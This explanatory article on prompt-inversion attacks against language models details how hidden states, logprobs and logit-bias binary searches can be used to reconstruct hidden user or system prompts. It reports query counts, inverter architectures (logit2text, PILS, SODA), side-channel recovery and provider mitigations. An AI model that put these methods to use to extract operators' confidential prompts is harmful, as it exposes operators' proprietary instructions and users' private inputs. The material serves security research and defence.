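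The proof treats the distance between the hidden states of any two different prompts as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are real-analytic, this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different states. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of landing on that set, and gradient descent can't compress a region that has volume into it. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

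A developer could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens identical input vectors. The theorem also assumes infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits. Above roughly 4,400 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share one. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, so the calculation does not show that any two sensible prompts collide.

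Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions and found none. They counted two hidden states as a collision only if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They first compared the states of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, which gave about 5 billion pairs per model. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, even the closest pair was at least 0.6 apart. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave up to 343 billion pairs per model. Versions of the models with parameters rounded to 4 or 8 bits had no collisions either. Even so, these tests cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

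The researchers also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from hidden states. It needs a copy of the model and the hidden state at every position of the prompt, not just the last. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can work from left to right:

1. It tries different first tokens until the model produces the observed first state.
2. It keeps that token and tries different second tokens until the second state matches.
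3. It continues in the same way to the end of the prompt.

For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, SipIt needs at most 640,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of that length. It also uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first. It recovered all of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. It also recovered all of 50 shorter prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method tolerates errors in the observed states if each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

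*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different gradient-based method on GPT-2. The method adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's hidden state matches the observed one, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with its standard settings, and 97.5% with more steps and a longer list of nearby tokens to check. SipIt was at least 27 times faster and recovered every prompt in a direct comparison.

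The slower method has the advantage of detecting its own mistakes. After a wrong token, the recovered text no longer reproduces the observed states, and the mismatch becomes very large. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovered prompt is right without seeing the original.

An ordinary user can't run either attack, because chat services and their APIs do not normally return hidden states. The risk is greater for a company that stores these states or sends them between computers. Anyone who obtains them and has the model can recover the text, and a filter on the reply doesn't prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but they left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

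### From exact outputs to real ones

Hu and colleagues extended the theorem to token probabilities, which an API user may see. Their proof follows the same steps, but they also had to find parameters that give any two prompts different probabilities, not just different hidden states. Under the theorem's conditions, the exact next-token probabilities after a single query are therefore enough to determine the hidden prompt.

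They derived a similar result for text. Suppose an attacker scores each candidate prompt by the average log-probability of the observed replies given that prompt. With unlimited replies, sampled at temperature 1 from the full distribution, the true prompt gets the highest score. Every other candidate scores lower by the KL divergence between the true prompt's reply distribution and its own, which is 0.081 nats in the repairs example.

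Neither result provides a practical way to find the prompt. There is no known equivalent of SipIt for output probabilities, so published attacks train inverters to guess the prompt. Real outputs also contain less information than the exact probabilities in the theorem, because interfaces round the probabilities, return only a few of them or return only text.

Suppose two prompts differ in a minor detail, and the chance that the answer to a question begins with "Yes" is 50% under one and 50.01% under the other. An attacker who sees exact probabilities can tell the prompts apart with one query. If the interface rounds to the nearest percent, both probabilities appear as 50%, and repeating the query never helps, although a different query might. If the interface returns only text, the attacker has to count how many replies begin with "Yes". Each reply then provides about 0.00000002 nats of evidence,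 so the attacker would need around 260 million replies to reach odds of 180 to 1, far more than the 100 or so queries that Zhang and colleagues considered realistic.

Details that have so little effect are safe in practice from someone who sees only text. The instructions that make a product worth copying are more exposed, because they are valuable only if they noticeably change the replies.

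## How token probabilities are obtained from a model's interface

A language model's API may return token log probabilities (logprobs) along with the text of the reply. A response-matching filter checks only the text, and running it on the logprobs too would not help, because a list of numbers shares no wording with a prompt.

An attacker who wants token probabilities can limit each reply to one token, which is too short to contain the five-word sequence that a 5-gram filter checks for. The filter therefore passes every reply in the methods below, even if the attacker sends hundreds of thousands of queries.

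Suppose a customer asks the bike shop's chatbot for eight percent off, and the model has a vocabulary of only four tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| No | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| Sorry | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

With greedy decoding, the reply is "Sure". An interface that returns the full probability vector also gives the customer all four values in the third column. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production model whose API returned a score for every token. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) suggest this is probably because the full list is large and expensive to send, though providers may also want to prevent misuse.

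An interface that returns the top two logprobs gives only the values for "Sure" and "Yes", but even a short list can carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes classifiers trained to predict attributes of a model's input that the query had not asked about. With only the logits that a standard API exposes, accuracy fell but stayed above chance for many attributes, and the top 20 logits were enough to beat chance. But predicting one attribute is much easier than recovering a prompt's wording. The inverter built by Morris and colleagues did poorly unless it had almost all of the probability vector, so an attacker who gets only the top few values has a reason to look for the rest.

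### Finding a probability with a logit bias

Developers use a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's score, to block unwanted words, for example. If a caller adds a bias b to token i, that token wins once ℓᵢ + b exceeds the logit of the most probable token, ℓₘ. The smallest bias that makes it win is therefore, in effect,

b = ℓₘ − ℓᵢ

Logprobs have the same spacing as logits, so

log pᵢ = log pₘ − b

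In the example, "Yes" needs a bias of 1 to become as likely as "Sure", so its logprob is −0.44 − 1 = −1.44. Nazir and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign, which can't be right for a positive bias because it would give "Yes" a logprob of 0.56, and so a probability of 1.75. The algorithm that Morris and colleagues published has the correct sign.

The method works even if the interface returns only text, because the attacker only needs to see which token the model outputs. In an example with four possible tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Sorry" need logit biases of 1, 2 and 3 to become as likely as "Sure". Since the four unbiased probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "Sure" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.644, and the other three can be calculated from it.

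To find the smallest bias that makes a token the winner, the attacker repeatedly halves the range in which it must lie. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI's API accepted biases of up to 100. An attacker who starts with a range of 0 to 100 can narrow it to a width of about 0.024 in 12 queries, which gives the token's probability relative to the winner's to within about 1.2%. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the full vector for a single position in the reply takes 12 × 32,000 = 384,000 queries.

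A caller who can't set a bias could sample many replies and count how often each token appears, but rare tokens hardly ever come up. Morris and colleagues compared sampling with the bias search on a local copy of Llama 2 that imitated a restricted API, and the bias search produced useful values in fewer queries.

### Faster searches

An attacker needs far fewer queries if the interface returns logprobs and also accepts a bias. Suppose the bike shop's interface shows the top two logprobs. A bias of 5 on "Sorry" moves it into first place, and the interface returns −0.19 for "Sorry" and −2.19 for "Sure". The bias changes both logprobs, because softmax makes all the probabilities add up to 1, but it changes the gap between them by exactly 5. "Sorry" is now 2 ahead of "Sure", so without the bias it must be 3 behind. If the interface shows the top five logprobs, each query gives the values of four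 new tokens and one reference token. Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models.

They also showed that much tighter limits would not hide token probabilities. Suppose an interface returned only the logprob of the most likely token, and the caller could only lower a token's score by 1. Lowering "Sorry" frees a little probability for the other tokens, and the logprob of "Sure" rises from −0.440 to −0.420. From that rise, the attacker can calculate that "Sorry" has a probability of 0.032, even though it never appears in the output. The estimate is less precise for rare tokens because the rise is tiny.

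Text-only interfaces also allow a faster method, in which the attacker sets biases on many tokens at once. The returned token's biased score must be at least as high as every other token's, so each reply narrows the possible scores of many tokens. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best version averaged 3.7 queries per token and was more precise than searching one token at a time, which took 10.

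### Why a few thousand tokens are enough

All the counts so far assume that the attacker needs a separate value for every token in the vocabulary. In fact the values depend on each other, because the model computes all its logits from one hidden state h, which has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. If Wᵢ is the row of the matrix W that belongs to token i, and r is any reference token, then

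log(pᵢ / pᵣ) = ℓᵢ − ℓᵣ = (Wᵢ − Wᵣ) · h

The log-ratio of two probabilities is thus a linear function of h. If h has D numbers, D suitable log-ratios determine it, and h determines all the other probabilities.

Suppose that D is 2 in the bike shop's model, that h = (2, 1), and that W has these rows:

| Token | Row of W | Log-ratio to "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 2 |
| No | (0, 1) | 1 |
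| Sure | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Sorry | (0, 0) | 0 |

The log-ratios of "Yes" and "No" are 2 and 1, the two numbers in h. The attacker can add them to get the log-ratio of "Sure" without another query. The rows in real models are less simple, so the attacker has to solve D equations with D unknowns, but the principle is the same.

For a model with D = 4,096, the text-only search with 12 queries per token needs about 49,000 queries per generation step instead of 384,000. Nazir and colleagues make a similar comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting logprobs instead of queries. The full vector has 100,277 logprobs, but their method needs only about 4,600. They could collect 21 steps of output with fewer logprobs than the earlier method needed for one.

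Some choices of tokens make the attacker's estimate of h more sensitive to error. If "No" had the row (1, 0.01), its log-ratio would be 2.01, almost the same as for "Yes". An error of 0.01 in that value would change the estimate of the second number in h from 1 to 2 or 0, and a 12-query search can easily be off by that much. Nazir and colleagues had a related problem when they used the first D tokens of the vocabulary, probably because some had nearly dependent rows. Their inverter did better with D + 100 tokens chosen at random.

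An attacker doesn't need to know W. The log-ratios still equal h multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they normally contain the same information as h in different coordinates, and an inverter can learn to read them in that form. An attacker can also calculate the missing probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues first collect D full probability vectors whose logarithms are linearly independent. The logarithm of every later vector is a linear combination of these, so about D of its values are enough to calculate the rest. The initial collection takes many queries, but anyone can reuse it as long as W stays the same.

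The same structure can reveal that a hidden prompt has changed. A new prompt changes h but not W, so the model's outputs change but remain combinations of the same D vectors. Retraining the whole model would change W as well. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers could use this difference to check for unannounced changes, although retraining only the earlier layers would look the same as a new prompt.

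### Estimating D for a closed model

Providers often keep D secret, but an outsider can measure it by collecting outputs until new ones are always combinations of the old ones. Finlayson and colleagues did this with nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that D was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that it was actually 4,096, because model sizes are usually powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have raised the estimate. Nazir and colleagues use the upper estimate of 4,600.

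Carlini and colleagues measured D for five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed all five results. They published 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, but withheld the values for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. The value for babbage-002 is not a power of two, so the guess of 4,096 is less secure than it looks. These measurements are also the best evidence that the bias methods work on a commercial service as well as a simulated one.

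### What a search costs

Combining the query rates that Carlini and colleagues measured with the 12-query search gives these approximate totals for one generation step:

| What the interface allows | Queries per token | 32,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and top five logprobs | 0.25 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Bias of −1 and top logprob | 1 | 32,000 | 4,100 |
| Bias and text, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 118,000 | 15,000 |
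| Bias and text, one token at a time | 12 | 384,000 | 49,000 |

Even the smallest total is ten times the 100 or so queries that Zhang and colleagues considered realistic in 2023, and an attack on 16 steps of output would need 16 times as many. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They could tell the copies apart by the gap between the two most probable tokens, but doing so raised their estimate of the queries needed for a full vector of 100,000 tokens from 25,000 to 133,000.

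Their estimate for a text-only interface, 800,000 queries for the same vocabulary, is probably too low. It allows eight queries per token, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm. Repeatedly halving the range to reach their assumed precision would take 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million in total.

Money is unlikely to stop an attacker. At the prices Finlayson and colleagues calculated for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, a query with a very short prompt would cost about $0.000005. Even if a long hidden prompt made each query 100 times as expensive, 49,000 queries would cost about $25. Time and the risk of detection are bigger obstacles. At one query per second, a single step of the search would take nearly 14 hours, and an operator that monitors its traffic could notice thousands of one-token requests with different biases.

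The totals also leave out the queries needed to train an inverter. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on about two million prompts. Collecting one step of output for each prompt through an API would take about two billion queries, even if the API returned the top five logprobs. They ran open models on their own computers instead, so their results don't show how well inversion works with the less precise values that a search through an API produces.

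### How providers responded

In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting callers combine logprobs with the "echo" option. According to Carlini and colleagues, that combination had returned logprobs for tokens in the caller's prompt as well as the reply, so callers could collect many probability lists with one query.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped logit biases from affecting the top logprobs, which blocks the methods in the first two rows of the table because they depend on seeing how a bias changes the logprobs. The text-only methods still work, at roughly 15 times the cost for the faster one. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra cost for protection, and pointed out that the low-dimensional structure reduces that cost.

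Nazir and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's API offered a logit bias, greedy decoding and the logprob of the most probable token. These are enough for the text-only search, and with the logprob the attacker doesn't have to work out the top token's probability from those of the other tokens.

Removing the logit bias would be more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but developers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with an option to block chosen tokens. A caller could probably still learn the order of the top tokens, but not the gaps between their probabilities, by blocking the most likely token, then the next, and so on. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as temperature, might reveal logits over many queries.

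They also propose limiting how many different biases a caller can try on the same prompt. This would make it harder to collect thousands of values for one hidden prompt. But an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to keep a shared record of all users' queries, which is a privacy risk.

These changes were meant to protect the models' parameters. An operator that wants to protect a prompt can also prevent its own product from returning logprobs or passing on a customer's logit bias.

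### Hidden states from other sources

An attacker may be able to get hidden states without using the model's interface. Large models often run on several computers, each of which handles some of the layers and passes its hidden states to the next. An outsider can own one of these computers, for example when volunteers jointly run an open model. The outsider then receives a hidden state for every position in the prompt and could use SipIt, the algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, to recover the text.

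Hidden states can also leak through a computer's electromagnetic emissions. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They placed a magnetic probe against the circuit board at the processor and recorded its emissions while it multiplied h by W, which took about 22.5 milliseconds per token. They turned each recording into an image of its frequencies over time and trained an image-recognition network to estimate the 2,048 numbers in h from the image.

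The researchers multiplied each estimate by the model's public matrix W to rank all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. For 50 words with about 2,400 recordings each, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time. For words not in the training data, the best version of the method ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but almost never in the top five.

They also gave the estimated states to an inverter, which recovered the prompt's keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. However, every test prompt told the model to say a greeting followed by the keyword, and the researchers measured the model's state just before it produced the keyword. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method can recover a hidden prompt whose words do not appear in the reply.

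A real attack would also be harder in other ways. Alhalawani and colleagues took their training and test recordings from the same collection, fixed the processor's speed, and used a hardware signal to mark when each multiplication began. An attacker would need a similar device for training and a probe very close to the target. The method is therefore a possible threat to products that run a model on a customer's device, although the owner might find it easier to read the prompt from the device's memory.

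## Reconstructing the prompt from token probabilities

Once an attacker has a list of token probabilities, an inverter converts it into a candidate prompt. The inverter runs on the attacker's own computer, so a response-matching filter never checks the candidate.

### From one probability vector to a prompt

Morris and colleagues published the first inverter of this kind in 2023, and later papers call it logit2text. It needs the probabilities for only one token, the first after the prompt. T5, the model they adapted, normally takes a sentence as a series of word vectors with 768 numbers each. Llama 2's output is a single list of 32,000 probabilities, so the method first converts it:

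1. It takes the logarithm of each probability.
2. It cuts the list into 42 blocks of 768 numbers. The last block has only 512 real values, and zeros fill the rest.
3. It passes each block through a small neural network of its own, which turns the block into a vector that T5 can use.
4. T5's encoder processes the 42 vectors as if they were the words of a sentence, and its decoder writes a guess at the prompt.

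The blocks follow the order of the vocabulary, so tokens in the same block need not have related meanings. The inverter has to learn from examples which patterns of probabilities go with which prompts. Morris and colleagues also tried compressing the whole list into one vector, but this lost too much information, and BLEU fell from 38.5 to 4.1 in a small-scale test.

The researchers collected 2.33 million prompts from public instruction datasets and ran them through Llama 2 to get the probabilities. Nearly 80% of the prompts came from one dataset, with an average length of 21 words. The researchers kept 1% of the prompts for testing and trained the inverter on the rest for 100 passes. The inverter could handle at most 64 tokens.

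They trained one inverter for the base version of Llama 2 7B, which only continues text, and another for the chat version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also tested both on two unfamiliar sets of prompts, one of programming tasks and the other of messages, many of them toxic, from a dataset on helpful and harmless behaviour.

| Test prompts | Base model: exact match | Base model: token F1 | Chat model: exact match | Chat model: token F1 |
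|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 26.6% | 77.8 | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| Programming tasks | 10.5% | 74.9 | 8.2% | 73.9 |
| Helpful/harmless messages | 6.3% | 55.8 | 6.6% | 54.2 |

The inverter recovered about a quarter of familiar prompts word for word from the probabilities for a single token. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on the chat model's text instead, it recovered no prompts exactly.

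Exact recovery was much rarer for unfamiliar prompts. On programming tasks, the inverter still recovered most of the right words but usually got some detail wrong. On the helpful/harmless messages, its outputs were also too long, averaging 39.5 tokens when the real messages averaged 17.9.

The inverter was particularly weak at recovering names. One test prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter reproduced the structure of the question but substituted J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues inserted details from biographies into prompts. With the chat model, the inverter recovered 76% to 84% of countries, depending on the source of the biographies, but only 4% to 6% of first names and 1% to 2% of last names.

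This suggests that the general form of an operator's instruction is more exposed than an unusual string inside it. An inverter of this kind would probably recover "never offer discounts above" more easily than an access key, because the key is random and unlike anything in the training data.

### How much of the vector the inverter needs

Many interfaces return only the top few probabilities, so Morris and colleagues tested how well the inverter works with an incomplete list. They kept some of the 32,000 values and replaced the others with the average. The largest values were the most useful, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random selection. But the inverter recovered prompts poorly unless they kept almost all the values.

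An inverter trained on complete lists might do badly on incomplete ones simply because they are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore also trained new inverters on only the top k probabilities, using a smaller version of T5 and a million prompts of up to 16 tokens:

| Probabilities included | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Top 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
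| Top 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The 1,000 most likely tokens account for 98% of the total probability on average, yet an inverter given only those tokens' probabilities lost 44% of its BLEU score. This fits the earlier experiment with synonyms, in which much of the evidence about the prompt was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

The test shows that this inverter is of little use to someone who sees only the top five logprobs, but not that the missing values contain information the others lack. All 32,000 probabilities depend on the 4,096 numbers in Llama 2's hidden state, so most of the list is redundant. Nazir and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with an inverter that used about 4,200 values per prompt. On the base model, it recovered 27.0% of familiar prompts exactly, about the same as logit2text with all 32,000.

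The choice of values probably explains the difference. Nazir and colleagues picked tokens at random once and used the same ones for every prompt, so each input number always had the same meaning. The top 1,000 tokens differ from prompt to prompt, which makes them harder for an inverter to learn from.

### Using several steps of output

Smaller inputs also make it practical to use more of the reply. Nazir and colleagues' method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), uses one of T5's input vectors for each token of output, compared with 42 for Logit2text. PILS turns each step's probabilities into log-ratios for the selected tokens, then passes them through a small network to fit T5's format. T5 receives the resulting vectors in order, so a 16-token reply becomes a sequence of 16 vectors.

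Nazir and colleagues used the same training prompts as Morris and colleagues and had the target model reply with greedy decoding. The compressed outputs for two million prompts at 16 steps took up more than 500 gigabytes, while the full probabilities would have needed about 4 terabytes at the same precision. Training took about a week on four GPUs.

In theory, the exact probabilities for one token determine the prompt, so later steps are unnecessary. But an inverter learns from a limited number of examples, so it has difficulty detecting a detail of the prompt that hardly affects the first token. The same detail may have a large effect later in the reply.

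Suppose a customer asks the bike shop's chatbot for its lowest price, and the reply begins, "The most I can take off is". The shop's discount limit has little effect on the probabilities of those words. But the next token has to be a number, and the probabilities of "five" and "ten" depend directly on the limit.

Nazir and colleagues saw something similar when they added one step at a time. In one example, the inverter recovered much of the prompt after a few steps, but recovered "felt" and "afraid" only later. It recovered "afraid" when the target model wrote "fear", and "felt" when the model wrote "have", so the clue was not always a related word.

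The extra steps greatly increased exact recovery on Llama 2 Chat:

| Steps in training | Steps in testing | Familiar prompts | Programming tasks | Helpful/harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, PILS did about as well as logit2text on familiar prompts, so the improvement comes mainly from the longer output. The inverter could also benefit from more steps than it had seen in training. One trained on 16 steps more than doubled its success on programming tasks when given 32 in testing. Training on 32 steps too added only three more points. Nazir and colleagues suggest that this works because T5 had learned to process longer sequences before they adapted it. The benefit eventually levelled off, and inverters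 trained on a single step gained nothing from extra ones.

The jump on programming tasks is probably related to how chat models answer them. When one test prompt asked for a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array, Llama 2 Chat began its reply by introducing a simple Python script that does this. The reply had probably not reached the word "array" after 16 tokens, but it had restated the whole task after 32.

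PILS also gives a filter more text to check than logit2text, which needs only one token of output. If the longer reply repeats enough of the prompt, the filter might block it. Nazir and colleagues did not test PILS against a filter.

### Results on Llama 3

Nazir and colleagues also trained an inverter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer chat model from Meta. They tested it with up to 32 steps, so the fairest comparison is with the Llama 2 inverters that had 16 steps in training and 32 in testing:

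| Target model | Familiar prompts | Programming tasks | Helpful/harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers hypothesize that Llama 3 is harder to invert because its *post-training*, the additional training that makes a model safe and good at following instructions, is more robust. The results for Llama 2 only partly support this. Recovery of helpful/harmless messages was much lower for the post-trained chat model than for the base model. The chat model often refuses to answer these messages, and a refusal may reveal little about the request. But recovery of programming tasks was higher for the chat model.

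The Llama 3 inverter was also trained for only 50 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the Llama 2 inverters. Nazir and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not separate the effect of training time from that of the model. It is therefore unclear how much harder Llama 3 is to invert, and one newer model is not enough to establish a trend.

### Why the figures for logit2text differ

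Anyone who compares these papers will find several success rates for the same method. For exact recovery on Llama 2 Chat, they range from 17.0% to 26.6%:

| Source | Llama 2, base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Nazir and colleagues, standard version | 26.6% | 17.0% |
| Nazir and colleagues, optimised version | – | 23.4% |

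Part of the confusion comes from the method having two versions. According to Nazir and colleagues, the 23.4% belongs to Morris and colleagues' variant optimised for Llama 2 Chat. The original paper shows signs of both versions. Its results table gives a BLEU score of 58 for the chat model, but its discussion mentions 52, which matches the standard version in Nazir and colleagues' table. The 52 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

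Chance may explain the rest. Morris and colleagues give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for the chat model, which implies a test on about 250 prompts. The 2024 figures from Zhang and colleagues have a standard error of 1.4 points, which implies about 1,000. The gap between 23.4% and 26.6% is only about one standard error, so two random selections of test prompts could easily produce it.

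The abstract of the version with the results above gives the exact-match rate on Llama 2 7B as 27%, which is the base model's figure rounded up, but the abstract on the website of the conference where Morris and colleagues presented the work gives 23%.

The choice of baseline affects how large an advance PILS seems to be. Its best result on familiar prompts, 51.1%, is three times the lowest figure for logit2text but less than twice the highest. The optimised version, at 23.4%, is the more suitable baseline because it was the best that Morris and colleagues achieved on the chat model. PILS slightly more than doubled that rate.

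### System prompts

Most of the prompts in these tests were single requests of the kind a user might type. Inverters do much worse on system prompts.

Nazir and colleagues tested their best inverter on two public collections of system prompts for Llama 2 Chat. One contains prompts that give a model a role, and the other contains prompts from applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. They asked the model one short question about itself and used the probabilities from its reply. They then adapted the inverter with 50 prompts from each collection and tested it on the remaining 103 role prompts and 29 store prompts.

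| | Role prompts: BLEU | Role prompts: token F1 | Store prompts: BLEU | Store prompts: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 7.7 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 34.1 |
| After adaptation | – | 50.7 | 16.4 | 43.7 |

The same inverter had a BLEU score of 39.3 and an F1 of 65.7 on the helpful/harmless messages, the hardest of the other sets. Nazir and colleagues did not report exact matches for system prompts, but the BLEU scores for those prompts are so low that there can have been few, if any. An F1 of 34 to 51 shows that the guess contains some of the right words, but not whether it contains the instructions that matter.

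The researchers attribute the low scores mainly to post-training, which discourages models from revealing system prompts. The training data may be another cause, since it consisted mostly of short instructions, typically about 20 words long, and a GPT Store prompt can be far longer. They expect that a large and varied collection of real system prompts would improve results considerably.

The experiment also made little use of an attacker's ability to ask many questions under the same system prompt. One question about the model's identity is unlikely to reveal a rule about refunds. Nazir and colleagues used a single question to isolate the effect of the system prompt, and they did not combine probabilities from replies to different questions. An inverter that combined them might recover more of the prompt.

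### Using an inverter on a different model

Training an inverter takes a lot of data, so an attacker would prefer to train one and use it on many models. Morris and colleagues tried their 7B inverters on the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models. On familiar prompts, the base-model inverter's token F1 fell from 78 to 55 on the 13B model and 53 on the 70B model. The chat-model inverter's score fell from 76 to 44 and 43, respectively. For comparison, GPT-4's guesses at the chat model's prompts scored 25.

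The problem is that information about the prompt appears in a different pattern of probabilities for each model. The size of the target model was probably not the reason. When Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters for four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all four inverters had BLEU scores between 38 and 40. A larger model thus seems no harder to invert if the inverter's training data comes from that model.

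Logit2text can't be used on a model with a different vocabulary, because the numbers in its input would stand for different tokens. Nazir and colleagues made PILS work across vocabularies by using the tokens that both models share, such as the 24,184 common to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The method searches for the Llama 2 hidden state that would come closest to producing Mistral's probabilities for those tokens, and gives the corresponding log-ratios to the inverter.

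The four-token example from the bike shop shows why the match is only approximate. In that model, the log-ratios of "Yes" and "No" to "Sorry" add to that of "Sure". Suppose another model gives log-ratios of 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 3.6 for "Sure". No hidden state of the first model can produce these values, because 2 and 1 do not add to 3.6. The closest fit by least squares is h = (2.2, 1.2), which gives 2.2, 1.2 and 3.4. The inverter then works with log-ratios that are each off by 0.2.

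The token F1 scores were far below the 84 that PILS achieved with 16 steps on familiar prompts for its own target model:

| New target model | Inverter | Familiar prompts | Programming tasks | Helpful/harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Logit2text | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | PILS | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PILS | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Text-only inverter | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

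In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built the text-only inverter shown in the last row. It did much better on Mistral than PILS did, although text contains less information than probabilities. Nazir and colleagues think PILS learns features specific to its target model, while an inverter that gets only text has to rely on more general ones.

Operators that use a closed model therefore have some protection from this kind of attack. An attacker can't run the model locally to produce training data, and an inverter trained for an open model is likely to do badly. Retraining the closed model would presumably also make an existing inverter less accurate. Operators that use an open model don't have this protection, because an attacker can download the model and train an inverter for it.

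### Searching for the prompt

An attacker who has the target model can also search for the prompt directly, without training an inverter. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, developed a search algorithm called SODA. It requires the model's internal parameters, the observed output and the length of the prompt, and works as follows:

1. It starts with an even mixture of all tokens at every position of the prompt.
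2. It runs the model on these mixtures and compares the resulting probabilities with the observed ones.
3. It calculates which changes to the mixtures would reduce the difference, and makes them.
4. It rounds each mixture to its strongest token and checks whether the resulting text produces the observed probabilities. If not, it continues from step 2, and occasionally restarts from random mixtures.

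SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences of one to ten tokens from a 33-million-parameter model, using the logits for a single output token. A logit2text-style inverter recovered only 3.9%. However, the comparison disadvantages the inverter, because much of its ability comes from T5's training on ordinary language, which doesn't help with random tokens. Skapars and colleagues also used a smaller T5 and fewer training examples than Morris and colleagues.

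SODA's main limitation is prompt length. On the small model, its success rate on random sequences fell from 98.5% at five tokens to 13.6% at ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested, it fell from 42.4% at five tokens to zero at nine. Ordinary sentences were easier, and with 100 starting points SODA recovered some as long as 17 tokens from the small model. But it recovered none of 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal data. The bike shop's 20-word prompt would probably be too long for SODA, as would almost any real system prompt.

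The results are still relevant to interfaces that return only a few logprobs. Skapars and colleagues repeated the search with partial lists, using random prompts of up to three tokens on the small model:

| Logits visible per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 43.8% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
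| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.2% |

With the top 100 logits for one token, or 0.2% of the list, SODA did almost as well as with the full list. With only the top five per token, it still recovered most prompts when it had 25 tokens of output. The poor results of logit2text on partial lists therefore reflect the limits of that inverter at least as much as a lack of information. The prompts in this test were extremely short, so the result doesn't show that five logprobs per token are enough to recover a longer one. But one inverter's failure to recover prompts from a short list doesn't establish that the list is safe for an operator to expose.

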